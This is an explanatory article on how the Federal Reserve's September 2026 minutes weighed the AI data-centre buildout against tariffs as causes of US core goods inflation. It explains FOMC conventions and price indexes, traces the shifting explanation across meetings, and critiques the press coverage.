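# AI investment, tariffs and US goods inflation in the Federal Reserve's September 2026 minutes

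## What are the Fed's minutes, and what is goods inflation?

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It tries to keep inflation near 2 percent a year, mostly by moving a short-term interest rate, which its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets. On 16 September 2026 the FOMC raised that rate for the first time since July 2023, and the Fed published the minutes of the meeting on 7 October. Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show the Fed ready to hike again in 2026* (2026) reports that several officials saw spending on artificial intelligence (AI) having a growing effect on prices, while the effect of tariffs, the taxes on imports, waned. To judge that remark, a reader needs to know how the Fed writes its minutes and how it measures prices.

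### The committee and its interest rate

Twelve people vote on the FOMC. Eight of them are the seven governors on the Fed's Board in Washington and the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The other four are presidents of the 11 remaining regional Reserve Banks, who rotate through one-year terms, as the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* explains. In 2026 those four seats went to the presidents of the Cleveland, Philadelphia, Dallas and Minneapolis Banks. The seven presidents without a vote still attend the eight meetings a year and argue their views, so 19 policymakers take part when all the seats are full.

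The Fed calls all 19 "participants" and only the 12 voters "members". The terms are easy to confuse, and Kitco News wrote "FOMC members" in its summary of the September minutes when describing the discussion among all the participants.

The committee sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which is the interest rate that banks and other deposit-taking institutions charge each other for overnight loans of the balances they hold at the Fed. Households don't borrow at this rate, but changes in it affect other short-term rates, then long-term rates, the exchange value of the dollar and the amount of credit, and eventually employment and prices. In September all 12 members voted to raise the range by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent.

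People who work with interest rates usually measure such small changes in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 25 basis points are a quarter of a percentage point. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) gave the September rise in both units, which a newcomer could mistake for two separate rises.

### What the minutes contain

The committee publishes a short statement on the day of a decision, the minutes three weeks later, and a complete transcript after about five years. According to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*, the transcript is delayed so that participants can speak candidly. *The FOMC meeting minutes* (Meade, Burk and Josselyn, 2015) recounts that until the end of 2004 the Fed released the minutes only after the following meeting, so they were of little help to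 anyone wondering what the committee was currently thinking.

They also quote Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, who told colleagues in 2006 that the statement is nearer to a consensus of the committee, whereas the minutes "try to express the range of views and discussion around the table". The minutes can therefore include a view that most people at the meeting did not share.

The minutes list everyone who attended and show how each member voted. But they do not identify who expressed which opinion, as Federal Reserve History's *Transparency* notes. Readers therefore cannot tell from the minutes which officials made the September remark about AI and tariffs, or whether any of them had a vote. Some of those officials may have said similar things in speeches. Otherwise, the public will have to wait until about 2031, when the transcript is due, to find out who they were.

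*Micro Minutes* (Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun, 2026) lists the six sections that the minutes have had since 2009. The first reports on financial markets and the Fed's own dealings in them. The next three come from the staff, the economists who work for the Board, and cover the economy, financial conditions and the staff's forecast. The fifth summarises the participants' views, and the last gives the decision and the members' reasons for it.

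The minutes roughly follow the order of the meeting. The staff present their analysis, and the participants question them on it. Then the governors and presidents each give their view of the economy, and the presidents generally add what businesses in their districts have told them. After that there is a second round, on interest rates, and a vote.

The minutes contain two kinds of claim about inflation, and neither is well described as the view of the Fed as a whole. The staff, who don't vote on policy, give a single joint assessment, usually with figures. The participants' section is a collection of opinions, some based on the staff's figures and some on conversations with local firms, and these opinions may well contradict one another. In September the staff named tariffs, energy and the AI buildout together as the main reasons inflation was higher than a year before. The "AI buildout"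 is the Fed's phrase for the surge of spending on data centres, chips, servers, software and the power to run them. The view that one effect was growing while another shrank was attributed to several participants, not to the staff.

Changes in length also make minutes from different months harder to compare. Kevin Warsh took over as chair in time for the June 2026 meeting, and Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun found that the minutes of his first two meetings were the shortest since September 2008. Four of the six sections were at least 200 words shorter than in the last minutes under his predecessor, Jerome Powell. If a remark disappears between spring and summer 2026, officials may have changed their minds, or the drafters may just have shortened the text.

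### How many is "several"?

Because the minutes attach no names, they show how widely a view was held through a small set of counting words. Two notes by Fed economists put these in order. The later one, by Josselyn and Meade (2017), in *The FOMC meeting minutes*, has this ranking, from the largest group to the smallest:

- "all", "all but one" and "almost all"
- "most", or "majority"
- "many"
- "some"
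- "several"
- "few"
- "a couple", or "two"
- "one"

Readers may be surprised that "some" ranks above "several", since in ordinary English it could easily mean fewer. Its position is also the least settled part of the list. The ranking goes back to a 2005 article by Danker and Luecke, which left "some" out. Meade and her colleagues pointed out in 2015 that the minutes use the word fairly often, and the 2017 note then placed it between "many" and "several". The phrase "a number of" has no rank and means only that more than one person held the view.

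Neither note gives a number of people for the words in the middle, but simple arithmetic gives rough limits. Suppose that 19 people spoke and that the drafters kept strictly to the ranking, so that each word always stood for a bigger group than the word below it. "Most" would be at least ten of the 19, so "many" could be at most nine, "some" at most eight and "several" at most seven. At the other end, "a couple" is two, so "few" would be at least three and "several" at least four. "Several participants" would therefore be between four and seven people. These limits are not a Fed rule, and actual usage is surely looser, but they suggest that "several" is more than a stray comment and well short of half the room.

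A sentence that begins "participants judged", with no counting word, signals agreement or something close to it, and both notes treat such sentences as statements of consensus. Meade and colleagues found that consensus expressions made up nearly 60 percent of the counted expressions in the paragraphs on participants' discussion in 2005, but only about 25 percent in 2014.

The September minutes include examples from most of the scale. Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) quotes passages in which "most" participants thought another rate rise would probably be appropriate by the end of the year, and "several" considered the current rate to be holding the economy back only mildly or not at all. The other participants did not necessarily disagree with the "several", because these words cover only people who expressed a view, and some may not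 have raised the subject.

### Core goods and the two price indexes

A price index tracks the cost of a large basket of purchases over time, and inflation is the percentage change in the index. The Fed's 2 percent inflation goal is based on the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a government statistics agency. This index covers what people living in the United States pay for goods and services, and what others pay on their behalf.

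Food and energy prices swing widely, often for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the economy, so economists also look at core inflation, which excludes them. "Food" here means groceries, and restaurant meals stay in the core index, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Between Headline and Core* (2026). The same analysis finds that since 2001 the variance of core inflation, a measure of how widely it swings, was about half that of total inflation. When conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up the price of oil in 2026, total inflation rose dramatically. Core inflation also rose, but more moderately, which suggested that oil was not the only cause.

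Core goods are the physical products in the core index, such as cars, furniture, clothes and computers, and also software, which the BEA counts as a good. The rest of core is services, including rent and medical care. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) at the Fed, reports that software accounts for 1.2 percent of the core basket and 5.1 percent of the core goods basket, which implies that core goods are a little under a quarter of core.

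Americans hear more about a different measure, the consumer price index or CPI, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two agencies use many of the same prices. What differs most for present purposes is where they get their weights, meaning the share of spending that each product stands for. For the CPI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they bought. For the PCE index, the BEA starts from what businesses report selling, and relies on a census in which firms estimated how much of their sales went to consumers. (The two indexes also differ somewhat in what they cover and in the formula that combines the prices.)

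The two methods presumably give similar results for many products, but they differ widely for a few. Software, for example, weighs more than 30 times as much in core PCE as in core CPI, so a jump in its price can be conspicuous in core PCE and hardly register in core CPI. The overall gap in September 2026 was large. Warsh put core PCE inflation at about 3.2 percent and core CPI inflation at about 2.4 percent, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). An official who looked only at the CPI would have thought the Fed was much closer to its goal.

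The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) contain two staff estimates of core PCE inflation for August, which differ only in method. The 3.4 percent estimate uses the BEA's old method, and the 3.2 percent estimate uses a new one that the agency had announced for the end of September. Warsh's 3.2 percent matches the estimate under the new method.

### Twelve-month and annualised rates

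Those percentages are all 12-month rates, which compare prices in one month with prices in the same month a year earlier. The 12-month rate is steady and easy to understand, but it is slow to show a change because most of the period it covers is not recent. To measure recent price changes, economists use an annualised rate, which takes the change over a shorter period, often three or four months, and shows what it would be if it continued at the same pace for a full year.

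Suppose a price index stays at 100 for eight months, then climbs to 101.8 over the next four. The 12-month rate is 1.8 percent. The annualised four-month rate shows how much prices would rise if they kept climbing at that pace for a full year. A year has three four-month periods, so the calculation is 1.018 × 1.018 × 1.018 = 1.055, or an increase of 5.5 percent. The two rates differ because the first measures the rise over the whole year, while the second measures how fast prices have risen since they began to climb.

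The annualised rate shows a turn in inflation sooner, but it also magnifies anything unusual about those few months. It treats a one-off jump, or a rise that happens every spring, as if it would happen three times a year. The starting month also matters. Barbarino and colleagues began their four-month window in November 2025 because software prices took off then, which is a sensible way to study a surge but shows it at full strength. Software added 2.8 percentage points to the annualised rate for core goods over those four months, compared with half a point over 12 months.

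### Why a rise in goods prices needs explaining

For most of this century, core goods prices rose in some years and fell in others, and on average they hardly changed. The Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026) puts average inflation since 2000 at about 0.2 percent a year for core goods, compared with about 2.2 percent for all core items. Services prices rose faster than 2 percent a year throughout, but nearly flat goods prices kept average core inflation close to the Fed's goal.

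Between November 2025 and March 2026, core goods prices rose at an annualised 5.5 percent, up from 0.2 percent. Core inflation as a whole ran at 4.4 percent over the same months, about twice its usual pace. Goods are a little under a quarter of core, so their acceleration added roughly 1.2 percentage points to core inflation, more than half of the excess over its usual pace. Without software, core goods prices would still have risen at 2.7 percent.

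Four months is a short time, and the rise could have faded by the summer. If it lasts, goods prices will no longer offset services inflation as they did when they were flat, and services inflation would have to fall below its old average to bring total inflation back to 2 percent. The cause should be something that was absent or much weaker for most of the past 25 years. On timing alone, both the recent tariffs and the AI buildout fit.

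## What did the September 2026 minutes say about AI and tariffs?

Most press coverage of AI and tariffs after 7 October was based on one sentence in the minutes. In it, several participants observed that core goods prices were still rising quickly, as the effects of the AI buildout "appeared to increase" while those of "tariff increases waned". Kitco News quoted the sentence at length. Elsewhere in the minutes, participants made a broader statement about energy and AI investment, and the staff still included tariffs in their explanation of inflation. These passages are reasonably consistent, but they cover different prices and periods, and press reports sometimes conflated them.

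### The sentence about core goods

The officials observed that goods inflation "remained elevated", meaning that prices were still rising quickly, not necessarily faster than before. Tariffs had been pushing goods prices up, so a weaker tariff effect should on its own have slowed core goods inflation. The officials attributed the continued high rate to a second source of price increases, which was growing as the tariff effect faded.

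The September 2026 minutes are worded more tentatively on AI than on tariffs. They describe the effects of AI as having "appeared to" increase, whereas those of tariffs "waned". One likely reason is that tariffs are easier to study. A tariff has a known rate and starting date and covers only some products, so economists can compare those products with the rest. Spending on data centres has no starting date, and it can affect the price of a laptop through several steps, each of which also has other causes.

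The minutes refer to the effects of tariff "increases". The word matters because a higher tariff adds to inflation only while sellers are raising their prices in response. Its effect on inflation can therefore wane even though the tariff remains in place and shoppers are still paying the higher prices.

None of this settles which effect was larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the spring tariffs added 2 percentage points to core goods inflation and the AI buildout added half a point. By September the two contributions could have moved in either of these ways:

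| Contribution to core goods inflation (percentage points, invented) | Spring | September, case A | September, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| AI buildout | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Both together | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The officials could have made the same remark in either case, because in both the AI effect grows, the tariff effect shrinks and core goods inflation stays high. But the tariff effect is still larger than the AI effect in case A, whereas in case B it has become smaller. The sentence contains no figures, so readers cannot tell which case the officials meant, or whether they all meant the same one.

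It also appears to be a minority view, probably held by four to seven of the 19 officials. All 19 supported the September rate rise, 杨 reported in *美联储会议纪要：所有19名官员都在9月支持加息* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The minutes do not record a committee view on whether AI was taking over from tariffs.

### Energy and AI investment

The participants came closer to agreement on inflation more generally, noting that it was still high and that they had not seen enough progress in lowering it in recent months. They attributed some of the pressure to geopolitical events that had raised the price of crude oil and fuel, and some to AI. According to the minutes, as quoted by Kitco News, "surging AI-related investments were contributing to inflation pressures".

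This passage has no counting word, such as "some" or "several", which by the Fed's conventions signals near consensus. Far more participants therefore seem to have supported the claim that AI was adding to inflation than the comparison of AI with tariffs. But the claim with more support is vaguer, because it is about inflation in general and "contributing" could describe a large effect or a small one.

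The passage names energy and AI but not tariffs, which is probably the best evidence in the minutes that AI had replaced tariffs in officials' minds. If participants still saw tariffs as a major current pressure, we would expect the passage to mention them. But the evidence is thin, because the drafters were summarising the remarks of 19 people in a sentence or two. The remark about core goods also shows that some participants were still thinking about tariffs, and an effect that has waned may still be large.

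Some participants also thought that the AI buildout might push total demand above what the economy could supply in the medium term, which would add to inflation. Unlike the concern about core goods, this is a future risk, and it could raise wages and the prices of services as well as goods. Since "some" ranks above "several" in the minutes, more officials probably spoke about this risk than about AI's growing effect on goods prices.

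The other remark gives a reason to be careful with the price data. 李 reports in *美联储9月纪要释放重要信号*, also from Wallstreetcn, that a few participants noted that software prices and asset management fees had added a good deal to recent PCE inflation, and expected that contribution to fade when the BEA changed its methods. So a few officials thought that part of the recent inflation came from how the BEA measured certain prices. Software, one of those prices, belongs to core goods, the category in which several of their colleagues saw a growing AI effect.

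### The staff's three causes

The BEA had not yet published the August PCE index when the committee met, so the Federal Reserve staff estimated that month's inflation from the consumer and producer price indexes, which come out earlier. On the BEA's old method, they put total PCE inflation at 3.8 percent and core inflation at 3.4 percent. Total inflation had edged up, mainly because consumer energy prices rose again after falling for two months, while core inflation had not changed. On the new method, the staff expected each rate to be 0.2 percentage points lower, at 3.6 and 3.2 percent.

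Even these lower estimates were too high. Two weeks after the meeting, the BEA published August figures of 3.4 percent for total inflation and 3.0 percent for core, as Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Fed minutes*. By October the two rates had risen to 3.8 and 3.3 percent, according to Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026).

Total and core inflation were both higher in August than a year earlier, and the staff attributed this "mostly" to three causes:

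- the effects of past tariff increases
- higher energy and input costs that stemmed from geopolitical events
- dearer technology goods for consumers, which the staff linked to the AI buildout

The staff listed tariffs first and AI last, but they did not present this as an order of importance or say how much each of the three causes contributed. They also wrote "mostly," so there may be other causes.

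The staff's account seems at first to conflict with the view that the tariff effect had waned. The staff compared the 12-month rate for August 2026 with the rate for August 2025. If tariffs helped to make the later rate higher, as the staff's explanation says when read literally, they must have added more to prices in the 12 months to August 2026 than in the 12 months before.

The two accounts most likely differ because they cover different periods, and both could be correct. The participants gave no dates, but an effect that "waned" has presumably weakened over recent months. Tariffs could have pushed prices up strongly in late 2025 and only slightly by the summer of 2026. The 12-month rate for August 2026 would still include the earlier rises, while an official who looked at the latest few months would see a fading effect.

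They also differ in what they mean by the effect of AI. The staff's third cause is fairly narrow, covering only the prices of technology products that consumers buy. The participants as a group may have meant this too when they blamed "AI-related investments", but that phrase could also include the effect of so much spending on wages, electricity, building materials and total demand. A count of the mentions of AI in the minutes would therefore combine several different effects.

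According to 李, the staff expected the effects of tariffs, geopolitics and AI to fade gradually and inflation to return to 2 percent in 2029. They expected core inflation to edge down over the rest of 2026. But they had raised their inflation forecast for 2026 through 2028 since July, and they thought inflation was more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall below it. They gave the economic effect of AI investment and adoption as one reason for their uncertainty. A growing AI effect in September is compatible with this forecast if the effect peaks soon.

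### How the press reported the minutes

Kitco News ran its article under a headline in which the AI buildout "replaces tariffs as main driver". The minutes do not support this, because they do not rank tariffs as the largest cause earlier or AI as the largest cause now. If the headline refers to total inflation, it also leaves out energy, which could have contributed more than AI even if AI had overtaken tariffs. The participants named energy alongside AI, and the staff held it mainly responsible for the August rise in total inflation.

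The article is much more careful than its headline. It attributes the view to "several" officials and reports only that the effect of AI was increasing while that of tariffs waned. But its opening summary mistakenly says AI's growing effect is on "core inflation", when the officials were talking about core goods. Core goods make up a little under a quarter of the core index, so the error makes the remark sound much broader than it was.

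The Chinese account by 李 changes the meaning more subtly. It says core goods inflation *might* stay high as the effects of AI emerge and those of tariffs fade, but the officials were describing what had already happened. This makes the minutes appear to contain a forecast that the officials did not make in that sentence.

Other reports left out the comparison. Chinese state television's account, *美联储9月会议纪要：通胀水平仍处高位* (曹, 2026), accurately gives the participants' general statement about energy and AI investment, but only that, and omits that the staff still counted tariffs among the main causes. Reuters led with the officials' disagreement over why they were raising rates, and listed tariffs with energy among the price shocks that might recede.

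In the Associated Press report, Rugaber wrote that oil and the lingering effects of tariffs had raised costs, and that the rush to build data centres had "also played a big role" by driving up the prices of chips, computer equipment and electrical components. He did not say which of the three had the largest effect. He also wrote that many Fed officials thought inflation would be stuck between 2.5 and 3 percent even without the effects of oil and tariffs. If they are right, oil and tariffs cannot explain all of the inflation above the 2 percent goal. AI may explain some of the remaining 0.5 to 1 percentage point, but so may rising prices for services that have little to do with AI.

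The Washington Post's version is harder to judge because the wording here comes from a Chinese summary, and the original English may have been more cautious. According to *美联储官员：AI投资激增加剧了美国通胀压力* (2026), published by the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), the newspaper reported that officials increasingly saw the AI buildout, rather than tariffs, as the main factor behind the continued rise in goods prices. This is closer to the minutes than Kitco's headline in that it is about goods. But it too ranks AI above tariffs, which the minutes do not, and it turns "several" participants into "officials" in general. Further down, the same summary gives the remark about core goods correctly, with "several" officials and no ranking.

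It also says that officials expect inflation to return to 2 percent only in 2029, but that date appears to come from the staff's forecast. In the passage that Kitco News quoted, participants expected inflation to decline toward 2 percent "over the medium term under appropriate monetary policy", without giving a year.

The minutes of a single meeting cannot show that something is "increasingly" true, but the Post also analysed earlier minutes. It found that officials had rarely mentioned AI a year before and did so often in 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* similarly found more than 20 references to AI in the June 2026 minutes, against one in those of June 2025. Schneider (2026), in *Fed sees AI boom adding to inflation headache*, a Reuters report from later in October, made a more modest claim about the trend, writing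 that Fed officials increasingly acknowledged the boom as "helping drive inflation". That wording allows for tariffs and energy as other causes, and it fits the September minutes well.

The number of references to AI reflects how much attention it received at the Fed, not how much officials blamed it for rising prices. Many of the references in the September minutes have nothing to do with consumer goods. The manager who reports on financial markets relayed market commentary that heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure had helped push up yields on US government bonds. The staff credited the AI buildout with supporting business investment and drawing in imports of high-tech equipment. Officials would have had reason to discuss AI more often in 2026 even if it had not affected laptop prices.

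## How did the Fed's explanation shift from tariffs to AI?

In September 2025 Fed officials attributed rising goods prices mainly to tariffs. By June 2026 they also cited the conflict in the Middle East and the AI buildout. But the shift from tariffs to AI was not steady. In July 2026 several officials still thought AI had done little to raise consumer prices, and by October most expected its effect to fade along with that of tariffs.

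The table shows what officials blamed at each meeting. "Generally" presumably means wide agreement with a few exceptions, though it is not among the ranked words for how many officials held a view.

| Meeting | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Tariffs had raised inflation | Participants "generally" |
| October 2025 | Tariffs were part of the reason for higher goods inflation | Participants "generally" |
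| December 2025 | Tariffs had raised goods prices | Staff; "most" participants |
| January 2026 | Tariffs had raised core goods prices | Staff; participants "generally" |
| March 2026 | Tariffs were at least part of the reason for fast core goods inflation | "Some" participants |
| April 2026 | Energy was part of the reason for higher total inflation | Participants, with no counting word |
| June 2026 | Tariffs, the Middle East conflict and AI had raised total and core inflation | Staff; participants "generally" |
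| July 2026 | The same three causes | Staff |
| July 2026 | AI had so far had a limited effect on consumer prices | "Several" participants |
| September 2026 | AI's effect on core goods was growing as that of tariffs waned | "Several" participants |
| October 2026 | Tariffs, energy and AI would all add less to inflation over time | "Most" participants |

### Autumn 2025

When the committee met in September 2025, the staff estimated core PCE inflation at 2.9 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, participants generally agreed that the year's tariff increases had pushed inflation up, but disagreed on how much. Some thought the effect had been rather smaller than they had expected earlier in the year. A couple believed inflation would have been close to 2 percent without the tariffs, but a few others said progress toward the 2 percent goal had stalled even after allowing for tariffs.

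If those few were right, something besides tariffs was keeping inflation up, but they did not suggest it was AI. AI comes up once in the participants' discussion, where several thought it might reduce demand for workers.

According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, participants in October generally thought that higher goods inflation, which they attributed partly to tariffs, was raising core inflation by more than housing services were lowering it. Many expected core goods inflation to pick up further over the next few quarters, partly because firms had not finished passing on their tariff costs. Several mentioned businesses that were waiting for tariff policy to settle before changing their prices.

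Officials talked about AI much more in October than in September, though mostly in connection with share prices, investment and jobs. Many participants highlighted the heavy spending on AI and data centres, and some concluded that it would enable the economy to produce more. Officials tied AI to consumer prices only once, when a few participants suggested that automation and AI might lower inflation by helping firms absorb higher costs instead of passing them on to customers.

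### From December to April

The staff were more definite in December 2025, attributing a pickup in core goods inflation largely to higher tariffs. Most participants gave the same explanation, and many expected the effect of tariffs on core goods to wane, although some were unsure when.

The Federal Reserve's December minutes also record that some participants had heard from businesses about persistent cost pressures unrelated to tariffs. The minutes do not identify these costs, which could have been an early sign of the AI buildout but could also have been insurance or wages. A number of participants thought that technological progress, possibly including AI, could raise growth "without generating price pressures". Six months later, most participants were discussing how AI investment might prolong inflation.

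Officials also lacked recent data. A government shutdown had interrupted the official statistics, and the latest PCE figures available when they met in December were for September. Barbarino and colleagues date the start of the surge in software prices to November, so officials could not yet have seen the surge, or any part AI may have played in it, in the PCE index.

The data were only a little better in January 2026. The staff had PCE figures for November, but they suspected that problems collecting prices during the shutdown had lowered the November and December indexes. They again attributed the rise in core goods inflation largely to tariffs. Participants generally agreed, saying that core goods "appeared to have been boosted by the effects of tariff increases", according to the Federal Reserve's minutes.

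In the September 2026 minutes, the effects of AI "appeared to increase". The hedge may be a habit of style rather than a sign of special doubt about AI. The January minutes used almost the same hedge for tariffs, when hardly anyone at the Fed disputed that tariffs were raising goods prices.

In the January minutes, the staff also forecast that the effect of tariffs on inflation would begin to wane around the middle of 2026, and participants generally expected their effect on core goods prices to start diminishing during the year. In September 2025, most participants had already expected the price effects of tariffs to be over by the end of 2026. Several officials observed in September 2026 that the effects of tariff increases had waned, as the Fed had been predicting for a year.

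The Fed had expected the effect of tariffs on prices to fade, but it had not predicted that goods inflation would stay high anyway. Some officials may therefore have turned to AI partly by elimination, because the AI buildout was the obvious remaining candidate. This is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of AI's effect. If the effect of tariffs was fading more slowly than officials thought, they would have attributed too much of the inflation to AI.

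In the weeks before the March meeting, investors worried that AI would disrupt certain business models, not yet that it would raise inflation. According to the Federal Reserve's March minutes, the manager who reports on financial markets said these fears had lowered share prices and interest rates. Then the conflict in the Middle East began, and energy prices rose sharply.

*Data Insights* (2026), from the investment research firm Trend Macrolytics, reprints the participants' comments on inflation from that meeting. Some participants noted that core goods prices were still rising much too fast for the 2 percent goal, "at least in part reflecting the effects of tariffs". The words "at least in part" allow for another cause. "Some" also means fewer participants than January's "generally", but officials had not necessarily lost confidence in the tariff explanation. The drafters counted participants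 who brought up the pace of core goods inflation, and in March many others may have preferred to talk about oil.

In April, participants attributed part of the rise in total inflation to higher global energy prices, according to the next edition of TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026). They generally noted that core inflation had also moved further above 2 percent, and several remarked on how fast core goods prices were rising.

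### The turn in June 2026

By June, core inflation had become harder to explain with tariffs alone. The 12-month rate rose from 2.8 percent in November 2025 to 3.3 percent in April 2026, and the staff estimated 3.4 percent for May. They noted "some emergent price pressures that appeared unrelated to tariffs or energy prices" and saw an important risk that inflation would last longer than they had forecast.

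The change is easiest to see in how the Federal Reserve's staff explained the rise in core goods inflation. In December and January, they attributed it largely to tariffs. In the June minutes, they attributed it largely to "the effects of tariffs and AI-related price pressures", without indicating how much each contributed.

The staff attributed overall inflation to the costs of past tariff increases that sellers had passed on to buyers, to higher energy and other costs from the Middle East conflict, and to the surge in demand from the AI buildout. They also raised their inflation forecasts for 2026 and 2027, citing the buildout's effect on consumer prices as one reason.

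Participants generally gave much the same three causes: lingering tariff effects, disruption from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and strong demand for some goods and services due to AI investment. Six months earlier, most had attributed high goods prices to tariffs and had not mentioned AI as a cause.

They also made two predictions about AI, which are worth keeping apart because they concern different prices:

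- Many participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity.
- Most participants remarked that inflation could prove more persistent if the economy grew faster than its capacity to produce, as it might do partly because of AI investment.

The first prediction is about a few products that data centres also need, while the second is about total spending, which could raise the price of almost anything. More participants made the second prediction in June, since "most" means a larger group than "many". The September minutes attribute a similar concern about total demand to only "some" participants. The two passages are not identical, and an official who raised the point in June may not have repeated it. Still, if officials had been growing steadily more worried about AI, we would expect the group to be larger in September.

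AI also came up when participants discussed what to do about interest rates. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) quotes a passage in which most participants considered scenarios where inflation stayed high because of strong demand from AI, the Middle East conflict "or the effects of tariffs". Since the causes are joined by "or", an official who worried only about the conflict would count toward that "most", so the passage does not show that a majority expected AI to keep inflation high.

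The staff seem to have changed their minds about prices, not just their wording. Their sentence about core goods has almost the same structure as in January, with AI added, and a change in wording cannot explain the higher forecast. But June was also Warsh's first meeting as chair, and the new chair or the shorter format of the minutes could conceivably have changed the emphasis.

### What counting mentions of AI can show

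The financial blog Wolf Street counted 21 mentions of "AI" in the June 2026 minutes, up from eight in April. The June count is about right, since the abbreviation appears at least 22 times, including where the drafters spell it out. The June minutes were also shorter than usual, so AI's share of the text grew even more than the number of mentions.

Such a count measures attention, not blame. The difference becomes clear if we also count how many of the mentions link AI to higher inflation:

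| Minutes | Mentions of AI | Mentions linking AI to higher inflation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 8 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| June 2026 | at least 22 | at least 7 |

Mentions of AI fell by more than half from October to December 2025, then more than doubled by January. Nobody had yet blamed AI for inflation, so neither change came from discussion of AI as a cause. Even in June, about two-thirds of the mentions were about other topics, such as share prices, corporate borrowing, Asian exports and jobs. One June mention linked AI to lower inflation in the long run.

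The second column is therefore more useful than the first. It rises from zero in four sets of minutes to at least seven in June, which is good evidence that officials had begun to treat AI as a cause of inflation. It doesn't measure how large they thought the effect was or how many of them believed in it. One staff economist's analysis can produce several mentions, while a view shared by most participants may take up a single sentence.

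Word choice also affects the count. In September 2025 many participants noted strong "high-tech investment". In October many highlighted strong investment in technology, "particularly spending related to AI and data centers". They probably meant much the same spending both times, but only the October wording counts as a mention.

### Doubts in July

The staff repeated their explanation in July almost word for word. Total PCE inflation had been 4.1 percent in May and core inflation 3.4 percent, as they had estimated in June. They again named tariffs, the Middle East conflict and demand from the AI buildout, and viewed the rise in core goods inflation as "largely attributable to the effects of tariffs and AI-related price pressures", according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes.

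Several participants were less convinced, judging that AI's effect on consumer prices had been limited so far. This minority was probably about as large as the one that later described a growing AI effect in September.

These officials seem to contradict the staff, who had just named AI as one of the two main reasons for higher core goods inflation. They may have disagreed about the facts, or they may have meant that the effect was modest for consumer prices as a whole, which is possible even if it was large for core goods. They may also have been thinking of how much of the buildout's cost businesses were bearing. When a data centre operator pays more for chips, the consumer price index does not rise unless some of that increase reaches households.

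The July view is consistent with the one in September, because "limited so far" describes the size of an effect and "appeared to increase" describes its direction, and a small effect can grow. The same people could have made both remarks. Alternatively, one group may have doubted AI's importance while another was impressed by it, and neither persuaded the other. The minutes do not name anyone, so readers cannot tell whether any official changed their mind over the summer.

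The change was clearer in the lists of causes. Tariffs came first in the participants' June list, so their absence from the corresponding passage in September is more significant. The staff, however, kept tariffs among their three causes throughout.

The staff changed how they described AI. In June and July they blamed the surge in demand that came with the buildout, but in September they narrowed this to the prices of consumer technology goods, an explanation that is easier to check against price data.

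### October: AI joins the list of fading causes

The committee met again on 27–28 October 2026, and the Fed published the minutes on 18 November. In *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, Rogers (2026) reports that a few participants thought the decision to leave rates unchanged was a close call.

*Gold prices remain under pressure* (Christensen, 2026) quotes the minutes' passage on the outlook. Most participants expected inflation to stay high in the near term and then decline toward 2 percent. They expected the decline because the effects of tariffs would wane, energy would contribute less, and there would be "a moderation of the pressures associated with the AI buildout".

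The accounts by Christensen, Rogers and Rugaber do not mention the September comparison, in which AI's effect grew as that of tariffs waned. The October passage instead groups AI and tariffs as two pressures that should both ease. It still implies that AI was adding to inflation, and it refers to "most" officials, a much larger group than September's "several". But the tone is softer, because these officials expected the pressure to pass.

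This is a real change from June. Participants then expected inflation to come down as the effects of tariffs, energy prices and supply disruptions faded. They did not include AI among the fading causes, and many of them expected it to go on raising the prices of technology products and electricity. By October most had added AI to the list. (The two views could both be correct if AI keeps prices rising for a year or two and then stops, as neither passage gives a date.)

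The passage also suggests that officials thought tariffs were still adding to inflation in October, since most of them expected a waning tariff effect to lower it. That fits the staff's September account better than it fits headlines about AI having replaced tariffs.

Officials were not confident in this outlook. The "vast majority" thought inflation was more likely to come in above their expectations than below them, and in the passage Christensen quotes they cited energy prices and shortages of refined fuel, not AI. Rugaber describes their worry differently, as a fear that inflation could persist even if fuel prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI faded. He may be describing a different sentence of the minutes, because the one Christensen quotes is about energy prices rising.

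Some Fed officials already shared the fear that Rugaber describes. On the day the minutes came out, Governor Christopher Waller said that inflation was spreading to more goods and services, and that businesses seemed increasingly willing to pass on their rising costs. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, had voiced a similar concern the week before. Both were worried about how firms respond to higher costs, whether from a tariff, an oil shock or a chip shortage.

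## How does spending on data centres raise the price of consumer goods?

Data-centre operators and households compete for some of the same products, most clearly memory chips, which go into AI servers as well as laptops, phones and game consoles. It is fairly easy to trace how data-centre orders for these chips raise shop prices. Scarce computing capacity can also raise the price of software. Software accounted for about half of core goods inflation in early 2026, but the evidence that AI was the cause is weaker than it is for memory chips.

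### How much are companies spending?

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that build and run the largest data centres. Using company reports, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October.

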